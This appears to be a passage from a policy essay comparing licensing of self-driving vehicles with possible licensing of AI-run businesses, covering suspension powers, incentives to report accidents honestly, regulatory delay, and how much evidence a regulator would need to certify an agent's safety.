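Licensing lets a regulator ask for evidence before an accident, while a register of directors helps the public find the responsible person afterwards. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators before testing on public roads. If Arizona had required one in 2017, an expert could have asked Uber why it was removing the second operator and who would watch the videos. Similarly, the charger company would have to explain how it checks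 a new factory before its agent can pay one.

A licence also brings continuing reporting and oversight. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act lets the government demand documents from a company, summon its current or former workers for questioning and, with a warrant, search its premises. Officials must monitor how the vehicles perform and publish a yearly report. By contrast, Britain checks company directors' identities only once.

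The power to stop the business is probably the most valuable addition. Under the British Act, ministers can suspend an authorisation while they investigate a suspected fault, and it is a crime to operate a driverless car without authorisation and licensed oversight. Delaware's Secretary of State would have a similar power over AICs, but an AIC's owner could carry on the same business through an ordinary LLC.

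The same power can tempt a company to hide an accident. Suppose a suspension would cost the company $100 million, and an honest report has a 40% chance of leading to one. The expected cost of reporting is then $40 million. If the company hides the accident, it has a 30% chance of being caught, in which case it would certainly be suspended and fined $2 million. The expected cost of hiding the accident is therefore $30.6 million, so a company that cared only about money would keep quiet. For reporting to be less expensive, the fine would have to exceed about $33 million, or the chance of discovery would have to rise to about 40%.

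Naming a responsible person encourages accurate reporting, because the company cannot serve a prison sentence for them. An employee who faces five years in prison for a false report has a strong reason to report truthfully, even when a lie would save the company $10 million. The nominated individual and the licence support each other, because the regulator needs accurate reports to know when to suspend the business, and the threat of suspension gives the company a reason to falsify them. At Cruise, such a person would have had to explain why nobody made sure that officials knew about the dragging.

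The person would still need to hear about the accident, and a company could keep it from them. But they could hardly prove they had been diligent if they had never asked, so they would have a reason to insist on seeing the records.

### Delay, and the lack of a driving test for commerce

Licensing is slow. Britain passed its Act in May 2024 and will take more than three years to implement it fully. Waymo was providing over 500,000 rides a week in the United States by May 2026, according to a company statement in the Department for Transport's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026). If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, delay means more deaths. The department notes that human error contributes to 88% of collisions on British roads, but that figure does not show how many of those collisions software would avoid, or how many new ones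 it would cause. The crash in Tempe involved both human and software errors.

Licences can also protect large companies from competition. Waymo can afford lawyers, safety plans and negotiations with each city, but a small business selling phone chargers probably could not. If a country had a million AI-run businesses, no regulator could examine each as closely as California examines a handful of robotaxi companies.

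Dividing roles as Britain does could reduce the work. The state could authorise the company that supplies an AI agent and hold it responsible for how the agent generally behaves, while placing lighter duties on each business that uses the agent. This would resemble India's reliance on brokers. But a business has more control over its agent than an owner normally has over a self-driving car, because the business can rewrite the agent's instructions.

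A more basic difficulty is defining a competent agent. Britain requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is vague, but driving has a highway code, a test that millions of people have taken and detailed records of who crashes, whereas nobody has comparable records for a task such as buying chargers.

Driving also produces evidence quickly. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that a fleet does no worse, a regulator would need about 250 million miles without a death, which is roughly three divided by the death rate per mile. If Waymo's rides average five miles, its fleet would cover that distance in about 100 weeks. Less serious crashes are far more common, so they would give useful results much sooner.

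Suppose instead that the regulator wants to know whether the charger company's agent chooses a dangerous product less than 1% of the time. By the same rule, the regulator would need to see about 300 safe choices in a row. If the agent adds 20 new products a year, that would take 15 years, and the company would have replaced the AI model many times by then. Pooling results from other businesses would help only if their agents had similar instructions and bought similar goods.

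A regulator could test narrower skills in a simulation, for example by giving the agent 300 invented suppliers, some with forged safety certificates, and counting how many of the forgeries it accepts. Such a test would be worthwhile for agents that buy electrical goods or medicines. But it would be weak evidence of whether the same agent could safely negotiate a lease or hire staff, so a general licence to run a business would certify much less than a licence to drive.
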